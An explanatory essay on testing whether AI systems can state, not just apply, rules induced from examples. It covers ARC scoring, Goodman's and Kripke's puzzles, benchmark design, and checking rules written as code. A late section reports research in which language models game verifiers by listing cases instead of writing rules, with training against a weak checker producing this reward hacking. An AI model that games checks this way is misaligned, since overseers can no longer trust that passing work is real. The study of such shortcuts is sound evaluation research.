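# Testing Whether AI Systems Can State the General Rules They Learn from Cases

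## What it means to score a rule instead of an answer

Rule induction means drawing a general rule from particular examples, as children do when they learn the grammar of their first language. Most tests of this ability in AI systems score only answers. The system sees some examples, receives a new one, and earns a point for the right response. In a smaller body of work, the system has to state the rule, and researchers score the statement.

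Take a puzzle about lists of numbers, in which each list goes with one number:

- 3, 1, 2 → 3
- 5, 4 → 5
- 9, 2, 6 → 9

The answer for the list 8, 3, 7 is 8, but at least three rules produce it. They are picking the first number, picking the largest, and picking the number just before the smallest. All three rules fit the three examples, but they give different answers for a list such as 4, 9, 6, 1, where the first number is 4, the largest is 9, and the number before the smallest is 6. If the puzzle's author intended the largest number, a system that always picked the first would still get 8 for 8, 3, 7, and a marker who saw only that answer couldn't tell that the system had used a different rule.

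A *case* is a specific example, question or observation from which someone might draw a rule. The *target rule* is the one the designer used to produce the cases and hopes the system will find, here "take the largest number". The *stated rule* is the general rule the system gives in its response, in words, code or logic. *Answer accuracy* is the share of specific answers that are right, whatever rule produced them. A *held-out case* is one the designer keeps back until the system has stated a rule, then uses to test that rule. Here, 4, 9, 6, 1 would be a good held-out case.

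Inferring "take the largest number" from the three lists is induction, and applying that rule to get 8 is deduction. *Language Models as Inductive Reasoners* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2022) takes a two-part definition of induction from the philosophical literature. The conclusion goes beyond the premises, so they cannot prove it, and it applies to instances not included in the premises. For example, someone finds a white ball in a bag and concludes that all the balls in the bag are white. *A Survey of Inductive Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Chen, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes deduction as deriving necessary conclusions from general rules or premises.

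Once the rule is fixed, 8 is correct, but the rule itself can't be marked in the same way because, as Chen and colleagues stress, several hypotheses may account for everything observed. "Take the first number" fits the three lists as well as "take the largest" does. A designer who marks "take the first number" wrong is comparing it with an intention the system could not see.

### Finding, stating and applying a rule

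To answer a new case by using a rule, a system must at least find a rule that fits the earlier cases and then apply it. For anyone to score the rule, the system must also state it in a form that someone else could follow. *From Reasoning to Learning* (He and Chen, 2025) similarly divides research on language models into work on generating, applying and validating hypotheses. It doesn't treat stating as a separate category, presumably because a language model that generates a hypothesis in text has already written it down.

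Stating a rule should be tested separately from applying it, because people can often do one without the other. English speakers say "a big red ball" and not "a red big ball", but few of them could state the word-order rule they are following. A pupil may recite the rule for dividing fractions correctly and then get a division problem wrong.

A machine may also reach the right answer without using any rule. The dataset *MIRAGE* (2024) was designed to test rule induction and the answering of new questions separately. It found that language models were poor at reasoning through a rule, and that their final performance rarely relied on the rules they had induced. The models did better when one of the examples was close to the test question, which the paper calls neighbor-based reasoning. In the puzzle above, 8, 3, 7 resembles 9, 2, 6 because both have a high number, then a low one, then one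 in between. A system could copy the position of the answer from one list to the other and arrive at 8. If asked for a rule afterwards, it might well write "take the largest number", which is the target rule but played no part in its answer. These findings show that right answers can come about this way, but they are a poor guide to how often it happens today, because the models tested are at least two years old.

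### ARC, where the grid is the whole score

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet introduced in 2019, is probably the best-known test of induction from a few cases. In each task, the system sees a few pairs of small grids of coloured cells. The same hidden transformation turns the input grid into the output grid in every pair. It might fill each closed shape with yellow or slide every object down to the bottom edge. The system then receives a new input grid and has to produce the matching output grid.

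ARC Prize runs the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark and a yearly contest around it, and its page *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* gives the scoring rule. A system submits exactly two output grids for each test input, without having to state the transformation from input to output. It scores 1 if either grid matches the correct one exactly and 0 otherwise, and the final score is the average over all the test outputs.

An ARC grid is harder to get right by guessing than the list puzzle. A system that picked at random from 8, 3 and 7 would be right one time in three. ARC grids use ten colours, so a ten-by-ten grid can take 10<sup>100</sup> forms, and matching one exactly by luck is practically impossible. A correct grid is therefore strong evidence that the system has found *some* regularity in the cases. It is much weaker evidence about which one because, as with the answer 8, different rules can produce the same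 result.

Allowing a second attempt also makes a full mark slightly weaker evidence that the system found the rule. A system with two candidate rules can submit one grid for each. In the list puzzle, a system that could not decide between the first number and the largest could respond to 4, 9, 6, 1 with both 4 and 9, and get the full mark either way. The allowance can be defended as fair when the cases are ambiguous, but a full mark then need not reflect a choice between rules. The system also sees the test input from the start and can settle for any rule that works on that one grid, so the test grid does not serve as a held-out case.

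The contest used ARC-AGI-1, the original version of ARC, until 2024. Its 2025 successor, ARC-AGI-2, is harder for machines. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on that year's contest, says that a study with human participants established that people with no prior training can solve every task in ARC-AGI-2. In ARC-AGI-3, the system explores an interactive environment instead of receiving a set of examples.

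AI systems have since caught up. ARC Prize's *Results*, a table with entries up to 20 November 2026, lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scores 98.5% and 94.2%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 98.5% and 93.8%. Ten models in the table score exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, so that test no longer separates the best models from one another. ARC-AGI-2 still separates small models from large ones. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Mini scores 84.5% on ARC-AGI-1 but only 49.3% on ARC-AGI-2.

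The contest is scored separately. Entries run without internet access, which ARC Prize says excludes systems that call GPT or Claude over a network, and entrants must publish their code to be eligible for prizes. In 2025 the best entry scored 24% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, at a computing cost of $0.20 per task. The organisers announced the 2026 results on 4 December. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports a top score of 91.25%, by Yi-Chia Chen competing under the name Fields Model, and four teams above the contest's stated objective of 85%. Faisal also mentions a model with 76 million parameters, tiny by current standards, that was trained from scratch and scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. The scoring does not test whether a model like that could put any of its transformations into words.

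When the best systems failed most of these tasks, researchers learned a good deal from answer accuracy, because a wrong grid shows that the system either did not find the target rule or could not apply it. At 95% accuracy, there are few wrong grids left to learn from, and a right grid could come from the target rule, from another rule that happens to agree on the test grid, or from a resemblance to one of the examples. An unintended rule has to match the target on every cell of the test grid, so a system is unlikely to get through hundreds of tasks by coincidence. In most tasks, the most likely explanation of a right grid is that the system found something close to the target rule. But the score doesn't show how close, or in what share of the tasks. To find out, researchers have to ask for the rule, as they have done with ConceptARC, a relative of ARC that groups its puzzles by concept.

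### Earlier work that asked for the rule

Psychologists asked people for rules long before anyone asked a language model. In *A Study of Thinking* (1956), Jerome Bruner, Jacqueline Goodnow and George Austin used cards that varied in the number, shape and colour of their figures and in their number of borders. The experimenter chose a concept, such as "red crosses", and participants tried to work it out as they learned whether each card belonged. In computer science, researchers with the same aim developed inductive logic programming, whose systems use examples and background knowledge to construct rules in first-order logic, a formal language for statements such as "for every x, if x is a carnivorous plant, then x has a trap". A machine can check these rules, but Yang and colleagues list several limitations of the approach. Somebody must first translate the raw material into symbols, and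 a single mislabelled example can distort the result because the rule must satisfy every example. The systems also cannot recognise that "be able to" and "be capable of" mean the same thing.

The researchers proposed doing the whole task in English. For a dataset named DEER, an expert wrote about 1,200 pairs of rules and facts, starting each time from the rule and then searching the web and Wikipedia for passages that supported it. One item pairs passages on the Venus flytrap, pitcher plants and sundews with the rule "If a plant is carnivorous, then it probably has a trapping structure." A language model reads the facts and proposes a rule. Four more models then filter the proposals, each checking one requirement: the rule should not conflict with the facts, should be true of the world, should be more general than the facts, and should not be trivial (an incomplete sentence, for instance).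 With GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model that is now outdated, human annotators judged 45% of the unfiltered rules good. Filters that the researchers had trained for the task raised this to 70%, but also removed nearly half of the good rules.

Rules about the real world are difficult to test because a model may already have learned them in training. In one experiment in the paper, the researchers randomly removed half of the sentences from each fact and measured how closely the wording of GPT-J's rules matched the expert's. Its score fell only from 25.28 to 24.67, on a scale where filling in a template with random phrases from the facts scored 11.20. Perhaps what was missing from one passage survived in another, or perhaps the measure is too coarse to detect the difference. But it is also possible that the model had learned enough botany in training to write the rules without much help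 from the passages, in which case the test measured memory as well as induction. Invented puzzles have an advantage here, since no textbook contains the answers. They are also easier to score. As Yang and colleagues point out, when the pattern is designed and the rule is a program, one can run the program and compare its output with the expected output.

Much of the current field consists of invented puzzles. The survey by Chen and colleagues lists 17 benchmarks, which cover number sequences, lists, strings, grids, logical symbols, encrypted words and facts in plain English. Some have a rule as their target, such as a program, a logic rule or the general term of a number sequence. These fit the survey's description of the common task, which is to observe a few examples and produce the final rule. Others have an answer as their target, such as the sum of two numbers in an unfamiliar base,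 or the object in a scene that has a certain power. The survey lists ARC's target as "a grid conversion rule", although a system can earn full marks on ARC without ever writing one down. A good score on an "inductive reasoning benchmark" therefore doesn't necessarily mean that anyone has examined a rule.

The methods in the survey emphasize rules more than the scoring does. Several have a language model write candidate rules, check which ones cover the examples, and revise those that fall short. The written rule is often a means to a better answer, and scoring the rule itself requires a different test.

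### What building such a test involves

The designer first chooses the cases. The three lists at the start are consistent with too many rules; adding 4, 9, 6, 1 → 9 would eliminate two of the three rivals. The designer then decides how to score the stated rule. If the system writes its rule as code or logic, a computer can run it on held-out cases. If the rule is in ordinary English, a person or another language model has to judge whether "pick the biggest" amounts to the target rule, and how to score "pick the biggest, which always comes first".

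A designer who marks the rule and the answer separately can look for systems that reach 8 by the wrong rule, or that state the right rule but then give the wrong answer. Even when the two agree, the rule may not have produced the answer, and finding out whether it did takes experiments on the system itself.

The designer also has to decide where the cases come from. If the system chooses which lists to try, the test also measures how it searches. At the other extreme, the designer can supply a single question and ask the system for a principle that covers more than that question. The designer can then test whether the stated rule is useful by giving it to a system that faces new problems and counting how many more that system solves with the rule than without it.

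## Choosing cases that single out one rule

Even after a designer adds the case 4, 9, 6, 1 → 9 to the list puzzle, "take the largest of the first three numbers" still fits all four lists. Adding 1, 2, 3, 8 → 8 would rule that out, but "take the largest of the first four" would still fit. For any finite set of cases, someone can write a rule that agrees with the target rule on all of them and disagrees with it elsewhere, for example by adding "unless the list contains a number above a million, in which case answer 5". Finite cases therefore never determine a rule by logic alone, a problem philosophers call *underdetermination*.

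### Grue and quus

Nelson Goodman gave the best-known example in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). An object is *grue* if someone examines it before some future time *t* and it is green, or if nobody examines it before *t* and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit these observations equally well, but they imply different colours for an emerald that a miner first digs up after *t*. This definition doesn't require any emerald to change colour. A common shorthand, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) uses in passing, defines grue differently, as green before *t* and blue afterwards.

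Goodman argued that "grue" can't be rejected just because its definition mentions a time. He defined a partner word, "bleen", for things that are blue if someone examines them before *t* and green otherwise. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" could then define "green" as "grue if examined before *t*, and otherwise bleen", which makes "green" the word whose definition mentions a time. Goodman concluded that people prefer "green" because they have a long record of using it in successful predictions. Whether or not that explanation is right, the preference doesn't come from the emeralds, so a designer who expects a system to answer "green" is assuming that the system shares it.

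Saul Kripke's example, from *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), concerns addition. Suppose that you have never added a number as large as 57. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* gives Kripke's definition of a function called *quus*:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57  
x quus y = 5, otherwise

Someone now asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic objects that by "plus" you have always meant quus, so to be consistent with your past use you should answer 5. The sceptic grants that 68 and 57 sum to 125, and that you perfectly remember everything you have ever done or thought, but challenges you to name a fact about yourself that makes it true that you meant plus. Your past sums can't be that fact, because they fit quus as well as plus.

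Being disposed to give the sum, even for numbers you have never encountered, does not answer the sceptic. Some numbers are too long for you to have any disposition to add them, and the sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from addition only for those numbers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kripke also rejects the replies that addition is the simpler hypothesis, that meaning plus has a distinctive feel, and that you once learned a general instruction for adding. The last reply fails because the sceptic can reinterpret the words of the instruction in the same way as the word "plus".

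When choosing cases, a test designer faces Goodman's problem of which rule the evidence supports. Kripke's problem of what makes it true that someone was following one rule and not another comes up later, when the designer decides what a system's right answers show about the system.

### A proposal to test language models for rules

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) apply Kripke's argument to language models in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*. A model's training data take the place of your past sums. A model that gets every sum of the familiar kind right may have learned addition or a rule that differs from addition on longer numbers. Testing it on held-out sums doesn't show which, because a quus-like rule can also agree with any finite number of further sums. The researchers conclude that accuracy on held-out cases is not sufficient evidence that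 a model has learned a rule.

The researchers answer several objections. One is that training gives the model a disposition to add. They ask, as Kripke does, what shows that it isn't a disposition to quadd. Another is that a bias towards the right rule could be built into the model. They reply that this doesn't give it a general ability to learn new rules. A more technical objection comes from learning theory. A learner can assume that a universal claim is true and change its mind once, if a counterexample turns up, and it will reach the right verdict in the limit. The researchers reply that this assumes the words in the claim keep their meaning as the cases multiply, which is what the sceptic disputes.

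Kripke's own solution was that members of a community of speakers correct one another, and an answer counts as correct if it survives this correction. Barman and colleagues think this helps people more than models, since a model under test is checked only against recorded judgments about a fixed set of cases. That is true of a fixed benchmark, but a tester can also ask follow-up questions and add new cases.

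They propose testing two abilities directly. *Abstraction* means replacing particular values with variables to form a general function, and *recursion* means applying a fixed procedure repeatedly to its own output. To test abstraction, they paired each of 214 school word problems from GSM8K, a widely used collection, with a new problem that had the same structure. In one example, Janet produces 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The researchers supply the variables (a = 16, b = 3, c = 4, d = 2), and the model has to write the formula (a − b − c)d. It must then apply its formula to a laboratory that makes 347 ceramic blanks, sets aside 89 and 53, and sells the rest for $17 each.

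The example also shows why it is useful to ask for the formula. Janet earns $18, which is (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 but also 16 + 2, so someone who saw only the answer could not tell which formula was used. For the laboratory, the first formula gives $3,485 and the second gives $364.

Two of the ten models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B, scored almost the same when they solved the new problems directly, at 91.6% and 90.2%. When they had to use their own formulas, they scored 86.9% and 72.0%. With much larger quantities in the new problems, Qwen3-32B fell to 43.5%. It had written the correct formula for 191 of the 214 problems. It answered 181 of those 191 correctly with ordinary quantities, but only 90 with the largest quantities. Since the formulas were correct, the additional failures came from applying them.

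For recursion, the researchers gave models an explicit procedure for adding two numbers digit by digit. Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but it followed the steps correctly in only 24 of them. At 35 digits, it got 39 right.

Both Qwen models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, so the percentages matter less than the method. The researchers chose the variables, which makes the task easier than finding a rule from scratch. They also acknowledge that the original problems may have been in the models' training data. A more basic problem with the argument is that the new tests are finite too, so they can't satisfy Kripke's sceptic any more than the old ones could. Falling accuracy on long numbers also doesn't show that a model has learned something like quus. People make mistakes in 35-digit sums too, and as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, occasional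 mistakes don't imply that there is no fact about what a speaker means.

Asking for a formula still makes sense despite these objections. A list of right answers covers only the cases on the list, but (a − b − c)d covers every value of the four variables and so rules out a + d. A test can rely on the ordinary meaning of the minus sign, much as speakers rely on the ordinary meanings of one another's words, though a sceptic may still ask what the sign means.

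### Fixing the allowed rules

A designer can build a usable test without defeating the sceptic, by first fixing a set of allowed rules and then choosing cases that rule out all of them except the target. Such a set of cases has *identifiability*, which means that no other allowed rule gives the same output as the target on every case in the set. Two wordings that agree on all possible cases count as one rule.

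For each rival on the list, the designer can include a case on which that rival and the target disagree. Ruling out ten rivals never takes more than ten cases, and usually takes fewer, because one well-chosen case can eliminate several.

Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) built this requirement into HERO'S JOURNEY, a benchmark in the form of a text adventure. A guardian blocks the way, and the player has to arrive with the right weapon. Each guardian has a class, such as ranger or captain, and a role, such as prophet or chirurgeon (an old word for surgeon). In one of the tasks, the class sets the weapon's size and the role sets its colour. Nobody tells the player this, but the player can read accounts of earlier adventurers who succeeded. Suppose that there are two:

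- ranger, prophet → large red weapon
- captain, chirurgeon → short purple weapon

These cases leave the rule open. At least four rules fit both of them, and they disagree about the two remaining combinations:

| Rule | Ranger, chirurgeon | Captain, prophet |
|---|---|---|
| Class sets size, role sets colour (the target) | large purple | short red |
| Class sets colour, role sets size | short red | large purple |
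| Class sets both | large red | short purple |
| Role sets both | short purple | large red |

The two guardians have nothing in common, so everything about the weapon changes at once and the cases don't single out one rule. Adding a third case, ranger, chirurgeon → large purple, leaves only the target rule, because each of the four rules gives a different weapon for it. The new case shares a class with one earlier case and a role with the other. The designer can keep the captain who is a prophet as a held-out case.

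With three classes and three roles, showing every class and every role once is not enough, because three guardians that share no class or role leave the same ambiguity. Zheng and colleagues require the cases to link up. If the classes form one column of points and the roles another, and each case is a line joining its class to its role, there must be a path along the lines between any two points. Connecting six points takes at least five lines, and the benchmark shows six of the nine combinations and holds back three.

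Even a linked set singles out one rule only among the rules that are allowed. A rule that lists a weapon for each combination fits the three cases above, and it could assign any weapon to the captain who is a prophet. The rule "Class sets size and role sets colour, except for captains who are prophets" also fits. The designer has to exclude such rules, preferably in the instructions, where the system can see the restriction.

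### What the size of a rule adds

Ruling out rival rules is harder if the system sees only members of a category. Suppose it is told that 16, 8, 2 and 64 are members. No further member can rule out "all numbers", and further powers of two such as 4 and 32 will not rule out "even numbers". Yet most people would immediately say "powers of two".

The psychologist Joshua Tenenbaum, in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, used a number game to illustrate how examples can single out one rule. Eight people saw randomly chosen members of an unknown category of numbers up to 100, and rated how likely 30 other numbers were to belong to it. After seeing only 16, they gave most numbers fairly similar ratings, with 8 a little above 9. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated powers of two near 1 and everything else near 0.

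Tenenbaum's explanation is Bayesian, meaning that it starts with a probability for each candidate rule and updates it as cases come in. If the examples are random draws from the category, then a rule *h* with |*h*| members gives each of its members a probability of 1/|*h*|. For *n* examples *X* that all fit the rule:

p(X | h) = (1/|h|)<sup>n</sup>

If any example doesn't fit the rule, the probability is zero. Among rules that fit, smaller ones have an advantage over larger ones, and this advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples. Tenenbaum calls this consequence the *size principle*.

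Among the numbers from 1 to 100, the rule "powers of two from 2 to 64" has 6 members and the rule "even numbers" has 50. If the two rules have equal prior probability, then after the example 16 the odds in favour of powers of two are 1/6 to 1/50, or about 8 to 1. After four examples that are all powers of two, the odds are (50/6)<sup>4</sup>, or about 4,800 to 1. Both rules still fit, but four even numbers chosen at random would rarely all be powers of two.

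Tenenbaum's full model, which averaged the predictions of 5,083 candidate rules, accounted for 91% of the variation in people's ratings. A version that checked only whether each rule fitted the examples accounted for 74%. It matched people's ratings well after one example but did not reproduce how their judgments sharpened after four.

The size principle doesn't solve Goodman's problem. Tenenbaum mentions the rival rule "all powers of two, except 32 or 4", which has only four members, so size alone favours it over the plain rule by (6/4)<sup>4</sup>, or about 5 to 1. The plain rule is still preferred because the model doesn't include the rival among its candidates, which come from familiar properties such as odd, prime and multiple of ten, and from ranges of consecutive numbers. As with "green" and "grue", the preference comes from outside the cases. A designer shouldn't make that preference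 absolute. If twenty random draws had produced neither 4 nor 32, size would favour the rule with the exception by about 3,300 to 1, and it would be sensible to suspect that something was keeping those two numbers out.

The calculation also depends on how the cases were chosen. If someone picks numbers without regard to the category and labels each one "yes" or "no", the label "yes" for 16 is certain under both rules and favours neither. A designer who relies on the size principle should therefore tell the system that the cases are random members of the category. Including a non-member is often easier, because the single case "10 → no" eliminates "even numbers" however the designer chose it.

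### How many cases, and how clean

Once the cases identify the rule, extra ones are a precaution against careless reading, but they also make it more likely that a held-out case closely resembles one the system has seen. The system can then copy an answer, as the models in *MIRAGE* seem to have done. Zheng and colleagues found signs of copying in a task with few possible weapons, although in several other tasks performance rose until the cases identified the rule and then levelled off. In the size-and-colour task, copying a whole weapon always fails, because each of the nine combinations needs a different weapon and so the right one for a held-out guardian never appears in the cases.

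One mismatch is enough to eliminate a rule only if every label is correct. If one yes-or-no label in ten is wrong, a mismatch divides the odds on that rule by nine, because the probability of the observed label is 0.1 under that rule and 0.9 under its rival. Starting from even odds, the designer would then need four cases that separate the two rules, all favoring the same one, to reach odds of 1,000 to 1. The designer should also warn the system that some labels may be wrong, because a system that assumes they are all correct would have to add a strange exception to its rule to fit a bad label.

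Unlike an error, a real exception recurs. HERO'S JOURNEY has a task in which a guardian's class sets the weapon's size unless the guardian is a chirurgeon, who always requires a "great" weapon. The cases have to show each class in some other role, to establish the ordinary sizes, and chirurgeons of at least two classes. If they showed only one chirurgeon, the exception might belong to that combination of class and role. The designers then hold back one class of chirurgeon, along with a guardian of the same class in an ordinary role. A system has to apply the exception to the first but not to the second. The benchmark has no mislabelled cases, and Zheng and colleagues leave open how its findings carry over to noisy evidence.

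It does have *distractors*, cases unrelated to the rule. Each episode mixes in four accounts of adventurers whose opponents have other attributes and whose items follow no pattern. The system has to work out which accounts matter before it can find the rule, as it would outside a laboratory. But random items can form a pattern by chance, especially when there are only four, so a designer who adds distractors should recheck the allowed rules against the whole set.

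### Keeping out what the system already knows

A system may also get the rule from memory, as GPT-J may have done with the carnivorous plants in DEER. Psychologists have long dealt with this by inventing words. Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, adapted an experiment in which people had to learn what makes an object "wudsy". The objects vary in size, colour and shape, and the hidden rule might be "blue or small, but not both". Because the word is made up, the learner has to rely on the labelled objects. Loo and colleagues replaced the pictures with descriptions such as "medium blue rectangle". They chose the task partly because such material is unlikely to resemble a model's training data.

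The invented word hides the rule but leaves the ordinary words for colours and shapes in place. Zheng and colleagues go further in one version of their benchmark, replacing the names of attributes and items with syllables such as "krev_A". The change made little difference to the two models they tested with it. Made-up names are probably safest where the real ones suggest an answer, as when a large opponent seems to call for a large weapon. But they also remove some of the shared assumptions a designer relies on, since a system that doesn't know which labels are sizes has less reason to group them together.

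Published puzzles also risk *contamination*, because once a puzzle is online, it and its answer may enter the next model's training data. Designers can respond by generating new puzzles for each test. HERO'S JOURNEY has 20 variants of each task, with names drawn at random from a fixed list and a different division between shown and held-out cases. Barman and colleagues changed the story and the quantities in their word problems. Both methods prevent a model from recalling a particular answer, but neither changes the kind of rule involved. A model that had trained on many size-and-colour puzzles could assume from the start that each attribute sets one property. It would then need only three cases, one for each class and role, while a model without that training would need at least five. Its stated rule could be correct but would be weaker evidence that it can find an unfamiliar one. To test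 that ability, a designer needs new forms of rule as well as new names.

### When the system finds a rule the designer did not foresee

Even with careful design, some system will eventually state a rule that fits every case but looks different from the target. The marker should first check whether it is the same rule in other words. "Sort the list and take the last number" gives the same result as "take the largest number" on every list, if the sort is ascending. Rules with different numbers can also be equivalent. In another HERO'S JOURNEY task, class and role each contribute to the size of the weapon, and the player sees only the total. Adding one to every class's contribution and subtracting one from every role's leaves all the totals unchanged, so no case could show which version the designer had in mind. The reference answer that Zheng and colleagues give their judge model avoids this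 problem by describing how the two attributes combine without requiring particular values.

If the rule really differs from the target, the marker should look for a case on which the two disagree. For example, "take the largest of the first three numbers" and "take the largest number" give different answers for 1, 2, 3, 8. If the instructions allowed both rules and the system had seen no such case, the fault is in the cases, not the system. The marker should then record the rule as valid but unintended, not count it as an error, and add the missing case before anyone uses the puzzle again. The marker can also show the system the new case and ask for a revised rule, but should score the revision separately from the first attempt.

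A failure on held-out cases doesn't change this verdict. It shows that the stated rule is not the target, which the marker already knew, but it doesn't show that the system reasoned badly from the cases it was given. The unintended rule may still be informative. If a system repeatedly gives rules about position where people usually give rules about size, the designer learns about a tendency that a single mark for "wrong rule" would not record.

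The marker can, however, reject a rule that fits every case if the instructions exclude it. For example, if the designer asked for a rule that covers new lists, the marker can reject a table of the lists the system had seen. If the instructions ruled out exceptions that the cases don't support, the marker can also reject "take the largest number, unless the list contains a number above a million". If the instructions didn't rule out such exceptions, the marker has no good reason to call that rule invalid and has to decide whether simplicity should count towards the score.

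## Checking rules written as code or logic

When a system writes its rule as a program or a logical formula, a computer can run it on every case and compare the results with the correct ones, whether the rule is a single line or a program that simulates an entire game. The check is exact, but it covers only the cases the designer runs, so rules other than the target can also pass, including some that barely count as rules.

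### A list that passes as a rule

Inductive logic programming defines the task precisely. The system receives background facts *B*, positive cases and negative cases, and must find a hypothesis *H*. Together, *B* and *H* must entail (logically guarantee) every positive case and no negative case.

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, illustrate this with two trains. The background facts are that train0 has a red car, car0, and that train1 has a blue car, car1. Train0 goes east, which makes it the positive case, and train1 goes west. A good hypothesis, in the notation of the logic programming language Prolog, is:

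`eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, C), car_color(C, red).`

The sign ":-" means "if" and the comma between the two conditions means "and", so the rule means that a train T goes east if it has a car C and C is red. If T is train0 and C is car0, both conditions are true, so "train0 goes east" follows. Train1 has only a blue car, so "train1 goes east" doesn't follow. The hypothesis entails the positive case and not the negative one, as required.

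But so does this one:

`eastbound(train0).`

The list only repeats the answer for the one train that goes east. An *extensional check* tests only whether a stated rule gives the right label on each given case, so the list passes as easily as the rule about red cars. The instructions in the example exclude the list by requiring a minimal rule that captures a pattern in the trains' attributes, but the check doesn't enforce that requirement.

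Comparing the text of the stated rule with that of the target would detect the list, but it would also reject correct rules that order the conditions or name the variables differently. Running the rule on held-out trains would also detect the list, if the designer has any. Helff and colleagues found a way to detect it with the original trains.

### Renaming the trains

Their method, *Isomorphic Perturbation Testing*, gives every object a new name and changes nothing else. Train0 and car0 become t1 and c1, and train1 and car1 become t2 and c2. Train t1 still has the red car c1 and still goes east. The tester then runs the unchanged hypothesis on the renamed task. Under the rule about red cars, t1 still goes east and t2 does not. The list fails because it mentions only train0, and no train now has that name. A hypothesis that passes the original check but fails after renaming counts as a shortcut.

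The researchers gave 14 language models the 1,000 train puzzles of SLR-Bench, which has 20 levels of difficulty. The shortcuts took two main forms. In one puzzle, GPT-5-mini listed the eastbound trains as separate facts, from train0 to train9. In another, GPT-5 wrote something that looks much more like a rule, saying that a train T goes east if it has car0_1 or any of the other cars it named, up to car10_1. This has a variable and an "if", so a marker who checked only for those might accept it. It fails after renaming because the cars get new names too.

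Checking the rules only by their outputs would have badly distorted the results on the hardest quarter of the puzzles. In the table below, the last column is the sum of the first two.

| Model | Rules that survived renaming | Shortcuts | Score on an extensional check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | under 1% | 50% |
| GPT-5-mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 24% | 68% |
| GPT-5-nano | 3% | 74% | 77% |

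The smallest of the three models would have come first, with almost no rules to its name.

The number of shortcuts GPT-5-mini took rose with reasoning effort, from 0 at low to 32 at medium and 84 at high, although the paper's table of results adds up to 83 at high effort. Helff and colleagues suggest that some of the extra computation may go into finding shortcuts. But listing trains is an easy shortcut to find, and the model's share of real rules on the hardest puzzles also rose, from 8% at low effort to 44% at high. Perhaps a model that reasons for longer rejects more of its candidate rules after testing them, then gives an answer that is sure to fit. The researchers could not see the models' reasoning, so they could not distinguish between these explanations.

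The models also took more shortcuts on harder puzzles. Across all the models, Helff and colleagues count 40 shortcuts in the ten easier levels and 458 in the ten harder ones, though their table gives 41 and 459. GPT-5-nano produced 368 of them, so the totals mostly reflect one small model's behavior. GPT-5 took four shortcuts in 1,000 puzzles.

### Training against a weak check

The researchers trace the shortcuts to *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, in which a model is trained on problems and rewarded whenever an automatic checker accepts its answer. Four of the six models they class as trained with this method took shortcuts, while none of the eight they class as trained without it did. The comparison is suggestive, but the researchers had to assume how OpenAI trained its models, and two of the openly documented models, OLMo-3 7B and OLMo-3 32B, had this training and took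 no shortcuts. OLMo-3.1 32B, which had more of the same training, took 13.

A controlled experiment gives better evidence. The team trained two copies of a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model on SLR-Bench for about 500 steps each, rewarding one with the extensional check and the other with the check on renamed trains. They scored both copies with both checks throughout training, on a scale up to 10. For the copy rewarded with the extensional check, the two scores rose together until about step 250. Then the extensional score kept rising while the other levelled off, and they ended about 3.5 points apart. For the copy rewarded with the check on renamed trains, the two scores stayed together throughout.

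So training with a weak checker was enough to make one small model write lists on one kind of puzzle. This matters even for tests used only for measurement, because developers often train on problems like those in published tests. A model may therefore have learned what a typical checker accepts before it takes the test.

### What renaming does not catch

Suppose a system looks at the two trains and states that a train goes east if it has a car that isn't blue. This rule fits both trains. It still fits them after the cars are renamed, since car0 is still not blue when its name is c1. But a third train with a single green car would go east under this rule and west under the target rule.

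The same holds for any rule that doesn't mention objects by name. Renaming preserves every attribute and every relation between objects, so a rule that refers only to those must give the same verdicts afterward. A rule that passes the test therefore doesn't depend on names, but it may still use the wrong attribute.

A system can even list the cases without naming them. If every eastbound train has a different combination of colours, lengths and loads, the system can describe each train by its combination and join the descriptions with "or". The resulting rule is no more general than a list of names, but it passes the check. To catch it, a designer needs enough cases to rule out rival rules, some held-out cases, or a limit on the rule's length.

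### Cases that guarantee an answer

Hua, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *InductionBench*, took the first approach, using rules that rewrite strings of letters. One such rule is "change *a* to *b* when it comes straight after *b*", which they write as b ∘ a → b. With an alphabet of just *a* and *b*, the rule has this effect on the six strings of one or two letters:

- a → a
- b → b
- aa → aa
- ab → ab
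- ba → bb
- bb → bb

Given that each output letter depends on at most two neighbouring input letters, these six cases determine the output for strings of any length. More generally, if the rule depends on a window of *k* letters, all the strings of up to *k* letters are enough. The benchmark also has two families in which the condition refers to output letters instead of input letters, and a similar guarantee holds for them. The prompt gives the system the family, the window and the alphabet, which together define the rules the designer allows.

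Each of these functions also has a unique shortest set of rules, so answers can be marked automatically. *Recall* is the share of the correct rules that the system found, and *precision* is the share of its stated rules that are correct. *Compatibility*, an extensional check, is 1 if the stated rules reproduce every example and 0 if they don't. Hua and colleagues point out that a system could get perfect compatibility by turning each example into a separate rule, but its precision would be very low.

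OpenAI's o3-mini did best of six models in a setting with four letters, a window of four and three rules to find. On the family with input conditions, it found 73% of the rules, and 60% of the rules it stated were correct. It reproduced all the examples for only one function in ten, and the other five models never did. All six models date from early 2025 or before, so these scores are a poor guide to current systems.

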